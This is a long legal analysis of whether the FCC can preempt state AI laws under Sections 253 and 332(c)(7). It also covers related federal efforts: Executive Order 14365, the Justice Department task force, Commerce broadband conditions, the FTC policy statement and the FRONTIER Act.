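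The Tenth Amendment gives much less protection to state laws about private companies. The Supreme Court said in *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018) that Congress may not give orders to state legislatures, but may preempt state law when it uses one of its constitutional powers to regulate private parties. Congress can regulate interstate commerce, which includes most AI products. Section 253(a) is worded as a command to states, as is the preemption clause for airlines, which the Court treated as valid in *Murphy* because it gives private companies a right to do business free of certain state rules. Section 253(a) does the same for companies that offer telecommunications service.

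The attorneys general also point to consumer protection cases, such as their 2023 lawsuit against Meta over its social media services. Consumer protection is a traditional state function, but Congress has preempted parts of it many times. The states have to rely on the wording of Section 253 for these cases.

### Section 332(c)(7)

Section 332(c)(7), which the FCC also cited in the wireless proposal, gives even less support for preempting AI laws. It bars states and localities from using their power over the "placement, construction, and modification" of wireless facilities to prohibit wireless service or to discriminate unreasonably among similar providers.

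Section 253(a) can bar any kind of state or local legal requirement if its effect is serious enough. Section 332(c)(7) covers only decisions about facilities, so it does not reach a law on how a carrier screens calls, even if that law badly hurts the carrier. Congress also wrote that, apart from the listed limits, the Communications Act does not affect state and local authority over where facilities go. In the January filing, the States of California, Colorado, et al. call the use of Section 332(c)(7) against AI laws a "blatantly unlawful expansion" of FCC authority.

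Another weakness, which the attorneys general do not mention, is that Section 332(c)(7), unlike Section 253(d), does not order the FCC to preempt. A company that objects to a local decision normally goes to court, and Congress gave the FCC a specific role only in hearing complaints about local rules on radio emissions. The FCC has still interpreted the provision in general rulings, as it did with the permit deadlines in *City of Arlington*, but those rulings were about siting.

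The provision could apply to a few AI rules. The CPAC Foundation's Center for Regulatory Freedom, which supports preemption, told the FCC that state requirements for AI studies or audits can act as indirect moratoria. A city rule that withheld approval of an antenna until the carrier had audited its AI software would concern the placement of a facility, but a statewide audit requirement for hiring software would not.

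The attorneys general read too much into the FCC's request for "legal theories" when they call it an attempt to "crowdsource legal authority" and proof that the agency has none. Agencies often ask for comments on their authority, and whether the FCC has authority here depends on the statute.

### The case for a narrow ruling

Supporters of preemption have a good argument from the text of Section 253(a). The section covers every "statute or regulation" and any "other State or local legal requirement", with no exception for laws about technologies Congress could not foresee, so a law is not exempt just because it is about AI. In *Nixon*, the Supreme Court read the section's words about effects to include laws that do not "advertise their prohibitory agenda on their faces".

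The FCC could use this argument to support a ruling like the one INCOMPAS requested, which would preempt only state laws that stop carriers from using AI to run their telephone networks. Such a ruling would affect a small part of the economy and an industry the FCC has regulated since 1934, so it probably would not raise a major question. It would also free private companies from state regulation, which is the ordinary kind of preemption described in *Nixon*.

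The table compares this with a broader and a narrower ruling.

| Possible FCC ruling | Main legal problem | Likely result in court |
|---|---|---|
| Preempt all state laws that limit uses of AI | Most of these laws have no serious effect on telecommunications service, and Congress did not clearly authorize such a broad ruling | The FCC loses |
| Preempt state laws that restrict AI in telephone networks | The category could include mild rules, such as a duty to keep records | Uncertain; depends on how the FCC defines the category and what evidence it has |
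| Preempt one law that prevents a carrier from providing phone service | The FCC needs proof of the effect and must consider the exceptions | The FCC probably wins |

The FCC's reasoning about shared networks could make a narrow ruling much broader. In the wireline proposal, the FCC wrote that some state rules on broadband, such as price controls, appear to hinder companies from offering telecommunications service over the same lines. ACA Connects, a trade group, had said that broadband profits often determine whether a company builds a network. In September 2026, a cable industry group argued that the FCC can stop states from regulating broadband prices, according to Law360's *Cable Biz Insists FCC Can Preempt Broadband Rate Regs*.

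If the FCC accepts that argument, INCOMPAS could use it to support its claim that state AI laws discourage investment in fiber. But price controls directly reduce what a network owner earns, while an AI law would usually affect another company's product first, and the network owner's loss would be much harder to prove. The FCC would also be claiming power over most of the AI industry, so the clear-statement rule and the major questions doctrine would again be serious obstacles.

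## Whether the FCC could act by declaratory ruling on this notice

Even where the FCC has power to preempt a state AI law, it must use a lawful procedure. It has three options under Section 253:

- preempt a specific state or local law under Section 253(d), after giving notice and taking public comment
- issue a declaratory ruling that a category of laws violates Section 253(a)
- adopt a rule that sets a general standard for state and local laws, after publishing a proposal and taking comments

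The attorneys general most feared a declaratory ruling against state AI laws in general. Such a ruling would probably fail in court, though partly for reasons they did not give.

### Preempting one law at a time

A case under Section 253(d) usually begins when a company petitions the FCC to preempt a particular requirement. FCC rules require the company to send the petition to the government whose law it challenges, so the state knows which law is at risk and why. INCOMPAS and the other supporters of preemption filed comments, which do not start such a case.

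The FCC can also start a declaratory ruling proceeding itself. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FCC Proposes National Standards for Wireline Access to Rights-of-Way* (2026), a draft of the wireline proposal would have let the Wireline Competition Bureau, the staff office for wired networks, resolve "new and novel" petitions. The FCC removed that provision before adopting the proposal, and the law firm took the removal as a possible sign of caution. A petition against a state AI law would be novel, so the commissioners would probably have to vote on it.

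### The claim to rule on a category

In paragraph 56 of the wireline inquiry, the FCC claims that nothing in Section 253 stops it from ruling on a whole category of state laws. This claim comes from the Moratoria Order, where the FCC (2018) reasoned that Section 253(d) gives it a way to preempt specific laws but does not take away its general power to interpret the Communications Act. It also relied on its power under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) to issue declaratory rulings. It added that a general ruling lets states fix their laws before anyone challenges them.

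The FCC had to explain why this was consistent with *City of Rancho Palos Verdes v. Abrams* (2005), in which the Supreme Court wrote that when Congress provides one way to enforce a rule, it probably meant to exclude others. The FCC answered that it was only interpreting Section 253(a), not preempting any particular law. When Myrtle Beach, South Carolina, disputed a trade group's account of how it handled applications, the FCC did not decide who was right.

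That answer limits what a similar ruling on AI could do. If the ruling preempted nothing by itself, each state AI law would remain enforceable until a court, or the FCC in a later case, found that it violated Section 253. If the ruling were meant to stop enforcement itself, the FCC would be using its power under Section 253(d) and would have to meet that subsection's conditions.

The Moratoria Order is also a poor model for a ruling on AI because the FCC defined the laws it covered by their effect. An express moratorium was a written requirement that stopped a government from accepting, processing or approving applications for telecommunications facilities. A de facto moratorium had the same result through refusal or indefinite delay. Any law that fit either definition therefore kept companies from building. The FCC excluded fees, ordinary delays, and limits on cutting into streets where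 companies had comparable alternatives.

The category "laws seeking to govern or limit uses of AI" is defined by subject. The FCC cannot tell whether a law hinders phone service just from the fact that it concerns AI, so it could not reach one conclusion about all the laws in the category.

The FCC also had far more evidence in 2018. AT&T described an Ohio municipality that stopped issuing construction permits for 145 days and an Illinois city that banned cutting into resurfaced roads for five years. Uniti Fiber, a network company, listed 44 places in Florida with freezes on wireless equipment.

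Supporters of preemption have a fair precedent in the Moratoria Order, a declaratory ruling that grew partly out of a notice of inquiry. But in that inquiry the FCC had asked specifically about "moratoria on market entry or the deployment of telecommunications facilities", so a city that had frozen permits could see that its practice was at issue. Paragraph 53 gave Utah no comparable way to tell whether the FCC was thinking about its law on mental health chatbots.

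One of the cases the FCC cites in paragraph 56 also weakens its claim. In *City of Arlington v. FCC* (2012), before the case reached the Supreme Court, the Fifth Circuit agreed that the FCC could issue a declaratory ruling without a dispute between two parties. But the court was describing rulings on "concrete and narrow questions of law" that would have an immediate effect on specific situations. The question of whether states may limit uses of AI does not fit that description, unlike the question of whether a city may refuse all applications for six months.

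State laws that require carriers to get human approval before rerouting calls would be a narrow enough subject for a declaratory ruling. But nobody has shown the FCC that such a law exists, so the agency has little controversy or uncertainty to resolve.

### Gomez's doubts about blanket preemption

Before the attorneys general filed, Gomez (2025), in *Statement of Commissioner Anna M. Gomez*, had warned that recent court decisions limited the FCC's authority over state AI laws. When the FCC adopted the wireline proposal, Gomez (2026), in *Statement of Commissioner Anna Gomez*, raised a more specific problem. Section 253(d) tells the FCC to preempt "such statute, regulation, or legal requirement" once it has determined that the requirement violates the law. She wrote that this seems to allow preemption case by case rather than by blanket rule, and asked commenters whether a broader reading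 would survive *Loper Bright*, under which courts decide for themselves what a statute means.

Gomez voted for the proposal. Her doubts were about permits and fees, but they apply more strongly to AI laws. A 120-day deadline sets one limit for similar procedures, whereas a law on deepfakes and a law on fraud screening have little in common except AI.

In the wireline proposal, the FCC tentatively concluded that it need not examine laws one at a time. It noted that many courts have let companies challenge state requirements without going to the FCC first. But those decisions show only that companies can also use the courts, not that the FCC may preempt laws it has never examined.

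The FCC has a better argument if it first adopts a general test for when a law effectively prohibits service, then uses Section 253(d) to decide whether a particular law fails that test. Gomez's reading of the subsection would allow this approach, but not a rule that made every state AI law unenforceable at once.

### What notice the law requires

In the December filing, the States of Arizona, California, et al. call paragraph 53 "too vague to be actionable". They say that the FCC did not define AI, name a state law it might preempt, or identify any effect on telecommunications. They add that INCOMPAS, the Chamber of Commerce and Connect AI did not define AI either.

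The criticisms are accurate, but their legal importance depends on what the FCC does next.

| FCC action | Notice required | Explanation required |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of inquiry | None under the APA | None, because nobody's rights change |
| Declaratory ruling | The APA's notice rules for rulemaking do not apply | A reasoned decision supported by the record |
| Preemption of a specific law | Notice and public comment under Section 253(d) | Same as for a declaratory ruling |
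| Binding rule | The rule's terms or substance, or a description of the subjects and issues involved | A reasoned decision that also answers significant comments |

The states object mainly to a declaratory ruling, but they rely on notice requirements that the APA applies to rules. They would do better to start from Section 253(d), which requires notice and comment before preemption regardless of the APA. If a declaratory ruling blocked state laws in practice, the states could argue that the FCC was avoiding that requirement by calling preemption an interpretation.

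One case the states cite, *Georgia v. Wheeler* (2019), concerned a federal rule on which waters the Clean Water Act protects. The agencies had proposed to define some nearby waters mainly by their ecological and hydrological connections, then used fixed distances in the final rule. A federal trial court in Georgia held that the public had no fair warning of the change. The case supports the states if the FCC adopts a binding rule on AI laws without first proposing one, but it has little bearing on an inquiry or a declaratory ruling.

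*Environmental Health Trust v. FCC* (2021) involved an inquiry the FCC opened in 2013 into whether to revise its limits on radiation from cell phones and other equipment. The FCC closed the inquiry in 2019 without changing the limits. The D.C. Circuit sent that decision back because the FCC had not adequately explained why it dismissed evidence of harms other than cancer. The attorneys general cite the case for the notice the APA requires, but the court faulted the FCC's explanation, not its notice. The case also does not establish that the states can sue over an open inquiry, because the court was reviewing a final decision.

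The attorneys general also cite *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2012), in which the Supreme Court set aside indecency findings against broadcasters because the FCC had not given them fair warning of its policy. That decision rested on due process, which protects people and companies facing penalties. A state is not a "person" under the Fifth Amendment's due process clause, so the case only weakly supports the states' own objection.

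The most useful case is *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), which the attorneys general cite in a footnote. The Reagan administration had canceled a requirement that new cars have airbags or automatic seat belts, partly because it expected carmakers to install belts that drivers could easily detach. The Supreme Court held that the agency should have considered requiring airbags alone and had dismissed the safety benefits of automatic belts too quickly. Under the ruling, an agency must examine the relevant evidence and explain how it supports the decision.

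*State Farm* would apply to a rule, a declaratory ruling or a preemption order. To rule against state AI laws, the FCC would have to explain how evidence about particular laws, and not just a count of bills, supports a finding of effective prohibition. It would also have to consider a narrower ruling, since INCOMPAS itself asked for one.

### Whether a later notice would cure the problem

The FCC can answer much of the objection about notice by saying that an inquiry doesn't propose anything. It would be odd to require the FCC to name the laws it wants to preempt before it has asked whether any of them hinder phone service.

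If the answers persuaded the FCC to act, it could publish a fuller notice and take comments again. The attorneys general write that the process "cannot be cured based on the current notice", which leaves open the possibility that a new notice could cure it.

The states' objection therefore holds if the FCC goes straight from paragraph 53 to a declaratory ruling, but it would not stop the FCC from issuing a proper notice first. Even after a new notice, the states could make their *State Farm* argument about missing evidence if commenters still could not identify a law that had hindered service.

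The objection has a firmer legal basis in the wireless docket because the APA's notice requirement for rules applies directly there. The January filing by the States of California, Colorado, et al. makes the same complaint about missing definitions, laws and effects but doesn't cite *Environmental Health Trust*.

The FCC gave more detail there, in four paragraphs instead of one sentence. Because the APA accepts "a description of the subjects and issues involved", the FCC could argue that it had described the subject well enough. It could also argue that the states were not harmed, since they understood the questions and answered them at length.

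*Prometheus Radio Project v. FCC* (2011), which neither filing cites, suggests that this would not be enough. The Third Circuit threw out changes to the FCC's limits on owning a newspaper and a broadcast station in the same market because the FCC's notice had asked general questions about how to revise the limits without fairly telling the public what approach it was considering. The FCC asked similarly open questions about AI. The states could argue that they had to guess which laws were at risk, and so had no chance to offer evidence about how any particular law affects wireless service.

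A binding rule based on those four paragraphs would therefore be vulnerable to legal challenge. The FCC could reduce the risk by issuing a further notice with the text of a proposed rule, which would take a few months.

### What a ruling would be worth in court

A declaratory ruling would also give companies less protection than such rulings once did. In *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson* (2025), a medical practice sued a healthcare company over unwanted advertising faxes. While the case was pending, FCC staff issued a declaratory ruling that the federal law on junk faxes does not cover faxes received through an online service. The trial court believed it had to follow the ruling, and following it removed much of the case.

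The Supreme Court reversed, 6–3. Under the Hobbs Act, anyone directly challenging an FCC order must file in a federal appeals court, usually within 60 days. The justices held that this requirement does not bind trial courts to the FCC's interpretation. A trial court should give the agency's view appropriate respect but does not have to agree with it.

Suppose the FCC declared that Section 253(a) bars states from requiring phone companies to disclose their use of AI chatbots. If Utah then sued a phone company for failing to disclose one, the company would cite the ruling in its defense. The judge could interpret Section 253 independently, find that the company had never stopped offering phone service, and reject the defense.

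*McLaughlin* involved a federal statute in a federal court, whereas Utah would probably sue under state law in its own courts. The Supreme Court has not decided whether the same approach applies in state courts, though its reasoning does not suggest that state judges should be more tightly bound than federal judges.

An order under Section 253(d) against Utah's law would probably carry more weight. The FCC would have heard from Utah, examined the law and blocked its enforcement. Utah could ask an appeals court to overturn the order, but if it lost or missed the deadline, it would find the order hard to ignore. *McLaughlin* was about an agency's general interpretation, and the Court did not decide what happens when a state is the direct subject of an order.

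A category ruling could still influence states outside court. In the Moratoria Order, the FCC said that it expected governments to repeal existing freezes and not adopt new ones, and that it would apply its interpretation in later preemption cases. A legislature might drop an AI bill to avoid a lawsuit, even if the state would probably win. But if a state enforced its law, a company challenging it would need to persuade a judge. The 2018 orders had a similar limit. The Ninth Circuit noted that a company whose permit was late under the Small Cell Order still had to seek an injunction.

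### An adequate notice about one law

The FCC could avoid most of these problems by starting with one law and using Section 253(d). In paragraph 54 of the wireline inquiry, it had already asked providers for much of the information it would need. An adequate notice would contain:

- the citation and text of the provision at issue, including its definition of AI and who has to comply
- the telecommunications service affected, and at least one company that provides it or wants to
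- evidence of what the provision has done to that service, such as staffing costs, failed calls or a canceled launch, with enough detail for the state to check it
- an explanation of why that effect is a material inhibition and not an ordinary cost of compliance
- an analysis of the exceptions in Section 253(b) and (c), including, for a city's law, whether the state has delegated the power that the FCC says a city needs to use subsection (b)
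- the exact preemption proposed, such as barring the state from applying the provision to call routing while leaving it in force for everything else
- the legal authority for the order, and a deadline that gives the state and the public enough time to respond

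## Which federal body could set a national rule for AI

Even a lawful FCC order against one state law would not give technology companies what they want most, a single set of AI rules for the whole country. Congress could provide that. Since December 2025, President Trump has tried to make progress without Congress by assigning work to four agencies. As of early December 2026, none of them appears to have displaced a state AI law.

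### The argument about a patchwork

Companies that operate nationwide object to a "patchwork" of state rules. Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, argued their case at a conference in Washington on 1 December 2026. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that he cited online safety laws that make companies verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they could use to do it. Schruers also worried that states would define AI products differently, leaving developers unsure which laws apply to them. He said small businesses could bear especially heavy costs, and that some services might withdraw from states where compliance was too difficult.

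Complying with state AI laws costs companies more when the laws contradict each other than when they merely differ. If one state requires a chatbot to identify itself at the start of a conversation and another requires a reminder every three hours, a company can do both everywhere. But if one state requires a company to keep records that another requires it to delete, no single version of the product can comply with both.

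In November 2025, CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimated that preemption of state AI laws would save the federal budget roughly $600 billion by the end of 2035, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue. Wagener expected companies to adopt AI faster without state laws, and his estimate relied on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity.

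This federal budget forecast does not measure companies' compliance costs, such as spending on lawyers, audits or separate versions of a product. Its total depends heavily on assumptions about adoption. If preemption brought in only half the expected tax revenue, the saving would fall to about $320 billion.

Wagener also counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law. Companies have to comply only with the laws, and many of the 131 would not apply to any given company. To measure the cost of the patchwork, an economist would need to compare what similar companies spend under one state's rules and under several.

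The states mainly respond that Congress has left them to deal with AI by themselves. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative from Utah, argued on the same panel that states can test different approaches and give federal lawmakers examples to build on. Under his proposal, AI companies would have to make their safety protocols public and report incidents, and whistleblowers who work for them would have legal protection. He withdrew it earlier in 2026 and plans to bring it back.

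Fiefia would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government and keep children's online safety, deepfakes and fraud with the states. Much of the policy dispute is therefore about which subjects need a national rule.

Trump has argued that differing state rules are hardest on start-ups. That is more plausible for laws covering any business that uses AI to make decisions about people than for laws on the most advanced models. California's SB 53, for example, uses thresholds based on computing power and revenue, which most start-ups fall below.

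Industry groups also fight state bills one at a time. CCIA asked Connecticut's governor, Ned Lamont, to veto a broad AI bill in May 2026 because it risked "creating a fragmented regulatory environment", but he signed it. Although defeats like this help explain why companies want a federal law, they do not give any federal agency the power to act. In *Louisiana*, the Supreme Court rejected the idea that harm to a federal policy gives an agency authority that Congress withheld.

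### What Executive Order 14365 can do

Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, on 11 December 2025. He called for a "minimally burdensome" national policy and a framework that would forbid conflicting state laws.

The order cannot itself displace state law. The law firm Ropes & Gray explains that the order is neither a statute nor a regulation that Congress authorized, and that companies must keep complying with state AI laws unless courts invalidate them. The order can direct federal agencies to use powers they already have, and it gives four agencies five main tasks.

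| Agency and task | Deadline | Law cited in the order | Possible effect on a state AI law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justice Department: create a task force to challenge state AI laws | 10 January 2026 | None, though the order lists grounds for lawsuits | A court could block the law |
| Commerce Department: publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws | 11 March 2026 | 47 U.S.C. § 902(b) | None directly |
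| Commerce Department: deny certain broadband money to states with laws on the list | 11 March 2026 | 47 U.S.C. § 1702(e)–(f) | The state might drop the law to get the money |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC): issue a policy statement on deception and AI models | 11 March 2026 | 15 U.S.C. § 45 | None directly, though a court might find the reasoning persuasive |
| FCC: open a proceeding on a disclosure standard for AI models | 90 days after Commerce publishes its list | None | A valid rule could preempt conflicting laws |

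The FCC's task could have the most direct legal effect, because a valid FCC rule is binding federal law. But Trump cited no statute that would let the FCC set a national rule for AI.

### The FCC's disclosure standard

In its two infrastructure dockets, the FCC asked whether state AI laws obstruct communications services. The disclosure standard is a separate matter, in which the agency would decide whether to write its own reporting and disclosure rules for AI models. Those rules would override conflicting state laws.

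The day after Trump signed the order, Carr said on X that the FCC would begin the proceeding (Roy, *FCC to Start Mulling Federal AI Standards, Carr Says*, 2025). He repeated the commitment to senators on 17 December, the date on the attorneys general's filing, and told them, "We're open-minded on where that goes" (FedScoop, *Brendan Carr says FCC will be 'open-minded' on Trump order*, 2025).

The FCC does not appear to have opened the proceeding on disclosure by early December 2026. On 29 November, Broadband Breakfast described the past year's main attempts to override state AI laws as an executive order, a framework and a proposed agency statement. It did not mention the proceeding.

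The delay does not necessarily mean that Carr changed his mind. His 90 days begin only when the Commerce Department publishes its list of state laws, though FedScoop incorrectly reported that they began on the date of the order. Commerce missed its own deadline, according to MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026). If Commerce had published on time, Carr would have had until 9 June. Without the list he has no deadline, although the order does not stop him from starting early.

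Even if the FCC wanted to act, it would have trouble finding the authority. Section 253 does not mention disclosure rules for AI models, and Ropes & Gray notes that Trump did not explain how the section might extend to AI.

In the infrastructure dockets, the FCC's best reply to the states is that it can preempt a law on a subject it does not regulate. That reply would not help it adopt a disclosure standard, because the FCC would then be regulating AI developers itself and would need authority over them. *Mozilla* would be a serious obstacle in that case.

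The FCC could try to use its ancillary authority, for instance to require phone companies to report which AI models they use to block robocalls. Such a rule could override a conflicting state rule on call blocking, but it would fall far short of a national standard for AI models.

Gomez told the senators that without a comprehensive federal framework "there is nothing for the FCC to preempt". State AI laws exist, so she presumably meant that the FCC has no federal standard to preempt them with. The FCC could set one through a new rule only if Congress had authorized it to.

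Carr has some support among his colleagues for a national approach. Commissioner Olivia Trusty warned about fragmented state AI regulation at a conference in February 2026, according to the law firm Mintz (2026).

### The Justice Department and Colorado's AI Act

The Justice Department can ask a court to strike down a state law without making any rule first. Baker Botts' *March 2026* (2026) reports that Attorney General Pam Bondi has established the task force. Its sole responsibility is to challenge state AI laws that are inconsistent with the policy in Trump's order. But the task force still has to show that a law violates the Constitution or a federal statute or regulation, because conflict with the President's policy is not a legal ground for striking it down.

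One of the two grounds Trump suggested is that state AI laws unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce. The Constitution gives Congress power over interstate commerce, and courts have long read this as an implied limit on states, known as the dormant Commerce Clause. Under it, a state generally may not favor its own businesses over outsiders or excessively burden trade between states.

Most state AI laws treat local and out-of-state developers alike, which makes this argument difficult. The Supreme Court also weakened it in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). The Court let California ban the sale of pork from pigs kept in small pens, although most of the affected farms were in other states. A law is not invalid just because it makes out-of-state companies change their practices.

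Ropes & Gray adds that AI companies may find it easier than website operators to limit changes to one state. If a developer can give Colorado users a different version of its model, Colorado can argue that it regulates only what happens in Colorado. The developer would still pay for the second version, which is the kind of cost Schruers complains about. But cost alone does not make the law unconstitutional.

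The other suggested ground is that "existing Federal regulations" preempt state laws, but Trump did not identify any such regulations. He also wrote that his administration would act "until such a national standard exists", which makes it harder to argue that state laws conflict with an existing one.

Companies can challenge a state law without waiting for the Justice Department. They can raise preemption as a defense when a state tries to punish them, or sue state officials beforehand if there is a credible threat of enforcement. A state could even sue another state if it could show a concrete injury. The Justice Department could appear in court to support the challenger in any of these cases.

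Colorado was the first major test. Its 2024 AI Act required businesses that used AI for high-risk purposes to take reasonable care to protect people from "algorithmic discrimination" in areas such as housing, employment and education. Trump singled out the law in his order, writing that it might force AI models to produce false results to avoid unequal effects on protected groups.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and the Justice Department both brought suits over the act. Colorado replaced it before any court ruled, Broadband Breakfast reports. On 14 May 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed a new law that relies mainly on giving people notice. EPIC complained that the new version removes "many important safety and testing requirements".

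The administration got much of what it wanted, but it did not set a precedent. Courts usually dismiss challenges to provisions a state has repealed, so another state with a similar law could still win on every issue. It is also unclear how much the suits influenced Colorado's legislators, since businesses had opposed the act well before the Justice Department did.

Colorado revised its AI law without a federal mandate, which gives some support to Fiefia's argument that states can experiment. But businesses had spent two years preparing for requirements that the state then replaced, and companies that want a stable national rule can point to that uncertainty.

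### The Commerce Department and the broadband money

The Commerce Department was supposed to list state AI laws that are "onerous" and conflict with Trump's policy. The list had to include laws that make AI models "alter their truthful outputs" and laws that might unconstitutionally force companies to disclose information. The list alone would not make any state law unenforceable.

The list matters in practice because of the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) program, which gives states money to extend internet service. According to Mintz, the program had an estimated $21 billion left after paying for networks. Trump ordered the department to make states with listed laws ineligible for this money "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law".

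The Supreme Court requires Congress to state the conditions on federal grants clearly and expects those conditions to relate to the grant's purpose. Congress created BEAD in 2021 to expand broadband, so a state could argue that it never agreed to give up its AI laws in return.

Trump anticipated part of this objection by telling the department to explain how fragmented AI laws threaten broadband construction and "the growth of AI applications reliant on high-speed networks". INCOMPAS made much the same argument about investment in fiber. Both arguments are weak because a law on deepfakes has at most a remote effect on whether a rural town gets fiber.

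Trump told agencies to consider a different condition for other discretionary grants. States without a conflicting AI law would have to refrain from passing one, and states with one would have to agree not to enforce it while they received the money. Unlike preemption, this would let a state refuse the grant and keep its law.

Commerce does not appear to have published its list since missing the March deadline. Without a list, the main BEAD restriction cannot apply to any state. Even so, MultiState reports that the threat of losing money influenced Virginia lawmakers to hold back on AI legislation in 2026. Legislators deciding whether to pass a bill may give more weight to that risk than to the chance of winning in court two years later.

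### The FTC's theory of deception

The FTC has a clearer connection to AI products than the FCC does. Section 5 of the FTC Act bans unfair and deceptive business practices in most industries, so the FTC can already act against a company that lies about what its AI can do. Trump asked the FTC to explain when this ban preempts state laws that require changes to an AI model's truthful outputs.

On 1 July 2026, nearly four months after its deadline, the FTC voted 2–0 to seek comments on a proposed statement. In a press release, the FTC (2026) explained that an AI company could deceive consumers by distorting its system's outputs to achieve "undisclosed ideological objectives". Under the proposed statement, a state law that requires such distortion conflicts with federal law and gives way "to the extent it conflicts".

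Suppose an employer buys software that ranks job applicants by predicted job performance. To comply with a state discrimination law, the developer adjusts the rankings so they do not disadvantage older applicants. If the developer still advertises the rankings as pure predictions of performance, the FTC might call that deceptive.

But the developer could solve the problem by telling employers about the adjustment. PYMNTS's *FTC Proposal Puts AI Developers at Center of State-Federal Regulatory Conflict* (2026) also describes undisclosed changes as the source of the legal risk. If disclosure satisfies the FTC, the developer can obey both federal and state law, and the usual argument for conflict preemption largely fails. The FTC would have a better case against a state law that required an adjustment and prohibited the developer from disclosing it.

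"Truthful" output is also hard to define. An answer about the boiling point of water can be right or wrong, but a model that scores job applicants is making a prediction, possibly from data that reflects past discrimination, and an adjustment might make that prediction more accurate.

States can also point out that courts have not traditionally treated Section 5 as displacing state consumer protection laws, which states enforce alongside it, often in cooperation with the FTC. Ropes & Gray also expects states to raise the major questions doctrine, since the FTC would be claiming broad new power over AI under a general ban on deception. EPIC told the FTC in July that the agency "does not have the authority to preempt state law".

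A valid FTC rule can preempt a conflicting state law, so EPIC's objection is too broad if it refers to everything the FTC does. But the FTC proposed a policy statement, which explains how an agency intends to apply the law and, unlike a rule, does not bind companies or states. Under *Loper Bright*, a judge would also interpret Section 5 independently.

In July, the FTC used Colorado's AI Act as its example and said the act coerced companies to advance the state's "ideological objectives". Colorado had replaced the act seven weeks earlier. The comment period ended on 31 July, and the FTC's statement was still a proposal in late November. Even a final version would only give courts an argument to consider, and companies would still have to follow state law in the meantime.

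### What Congress rejected in 2025

Congress has clearer authority than the FCC to set a national rule because it can regulate interstate commerce and expressly preempt state laws about AI products. In their filings, the attorneys general accept that Congress should decide how far to preempt state laws, but Congress has struggled to agree on what should replace them.

In 2025, supporters of preemption tried to block state AI laws for 10 years through a budget bill, but the Senate voted 99–1 on 1 July to remove the provision. In November, Trump asked Congress to block state AI laws through the annual defense bill instead. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz were also calling for national standards, according to Insurance Journal's *Dozens of State Attorneys General Urge Congress Not to Block AI Laws*.

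On 25 November, 36 attorneys general asked congressional leaders to reject a moratorium on state AI laws. New York's Letitia James led the effort with her counterparts in North Carolina, Utah and New Hampshire. They wrote that rushing to block state laws while there were no national standards "risks disastrous consequences for our communities". They cited nearly the same state laws as those in the FCC filing three weeks later.

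Insurance Journal counted 35 states and the District of Columbia as signers of the letter to Congress, but the list from NAAG, the attorneys general's national association, has 32 states, the District and three territories. Every jurisdiction that joined the December filing against the FCC, except Colorado, also signed the letter. Another 14 signed only the letter, including Republican attorneys general from Idaho, Kansas, Louisiana and South Carolina. The letter opposing a moratorium therefore drew considerably more Republican support than the FCC filing.

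The attorneys general offered to work with Congress on "a substantive effort" to regulate AI, but they objected to removing state protections without providing federal ones. Congress left the moratorium out of the defense bill too.

### From a White House framework to the FRONTIER Act

On 20 March 2026 the White House published recommendations for a law that would set a "minimally burdensome national standard". EPIC called them "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems". The recommendations have no legal force unless Congress acts on them.

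Trump had already said in his December order that the recommendations should not propose preempting otherwise lawful state laws on child safety, AI data centers (apart from general permitting reforms) or a state's own use of AI. These exceptions would protect some of the laws the attorneys general care about, but not necessarily those on scams, rents or automated decisions.

In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. It combined new federal duties for advanced AI developers with a three-year restriction on state laws, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The duties included incident reporting, outside verification and whistleblower protection, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026).

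The draft offered more than the 2025 moratorium, but its preemption was still broad. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called it the best federal framework for advanced AI safety yet proposed, but judged it harmful overall because it would preempt so many state laws.

Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), on 23 July. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), Obernolte's office described it as part of the broader Great American AI Act framework. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, a level that only the largest training runs reach. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out heavier duties for bigger companies:

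- All covered developers would publish a report on each new model's capabilities and risks, and report critical safety incidents.
- Those with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would also publish a safety framework and undergo an annual independent audit.
- Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending would also need continuing assessment by a licensed outside organization.

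The bill concerns catastrophic risks, such as a model helping to cause at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write the detailed rules. The Secretary of Commerce could temporarily suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill's summary describes no role for the FCC, so if Congress adopted a national disclosure standard, the Commerce Department would probably run it.

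State attorneys general who opted in could receive incident reports and seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. For example, a large developer that failed to publish its safety framework for 30 days could face a penalty of up to $30 million.

In return, the introduced version would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risks, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting. The word "new" could suggest that existing laws would survive, but the summary lists California's SB 53, which was already in force, along with New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, as the kind of state law the clause targets. A court would have to decide from the bill's wording whether such a law could remain in effect.

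The bill would preserve general laws, rules for businesses and people who use AI, protections for minors, and a state's own purchasing rules. Most of the laws in the December filing would therefore remain in force. The FCC had asked about laws that "govern or limit uses of AI", and the bill would preserve most of those.

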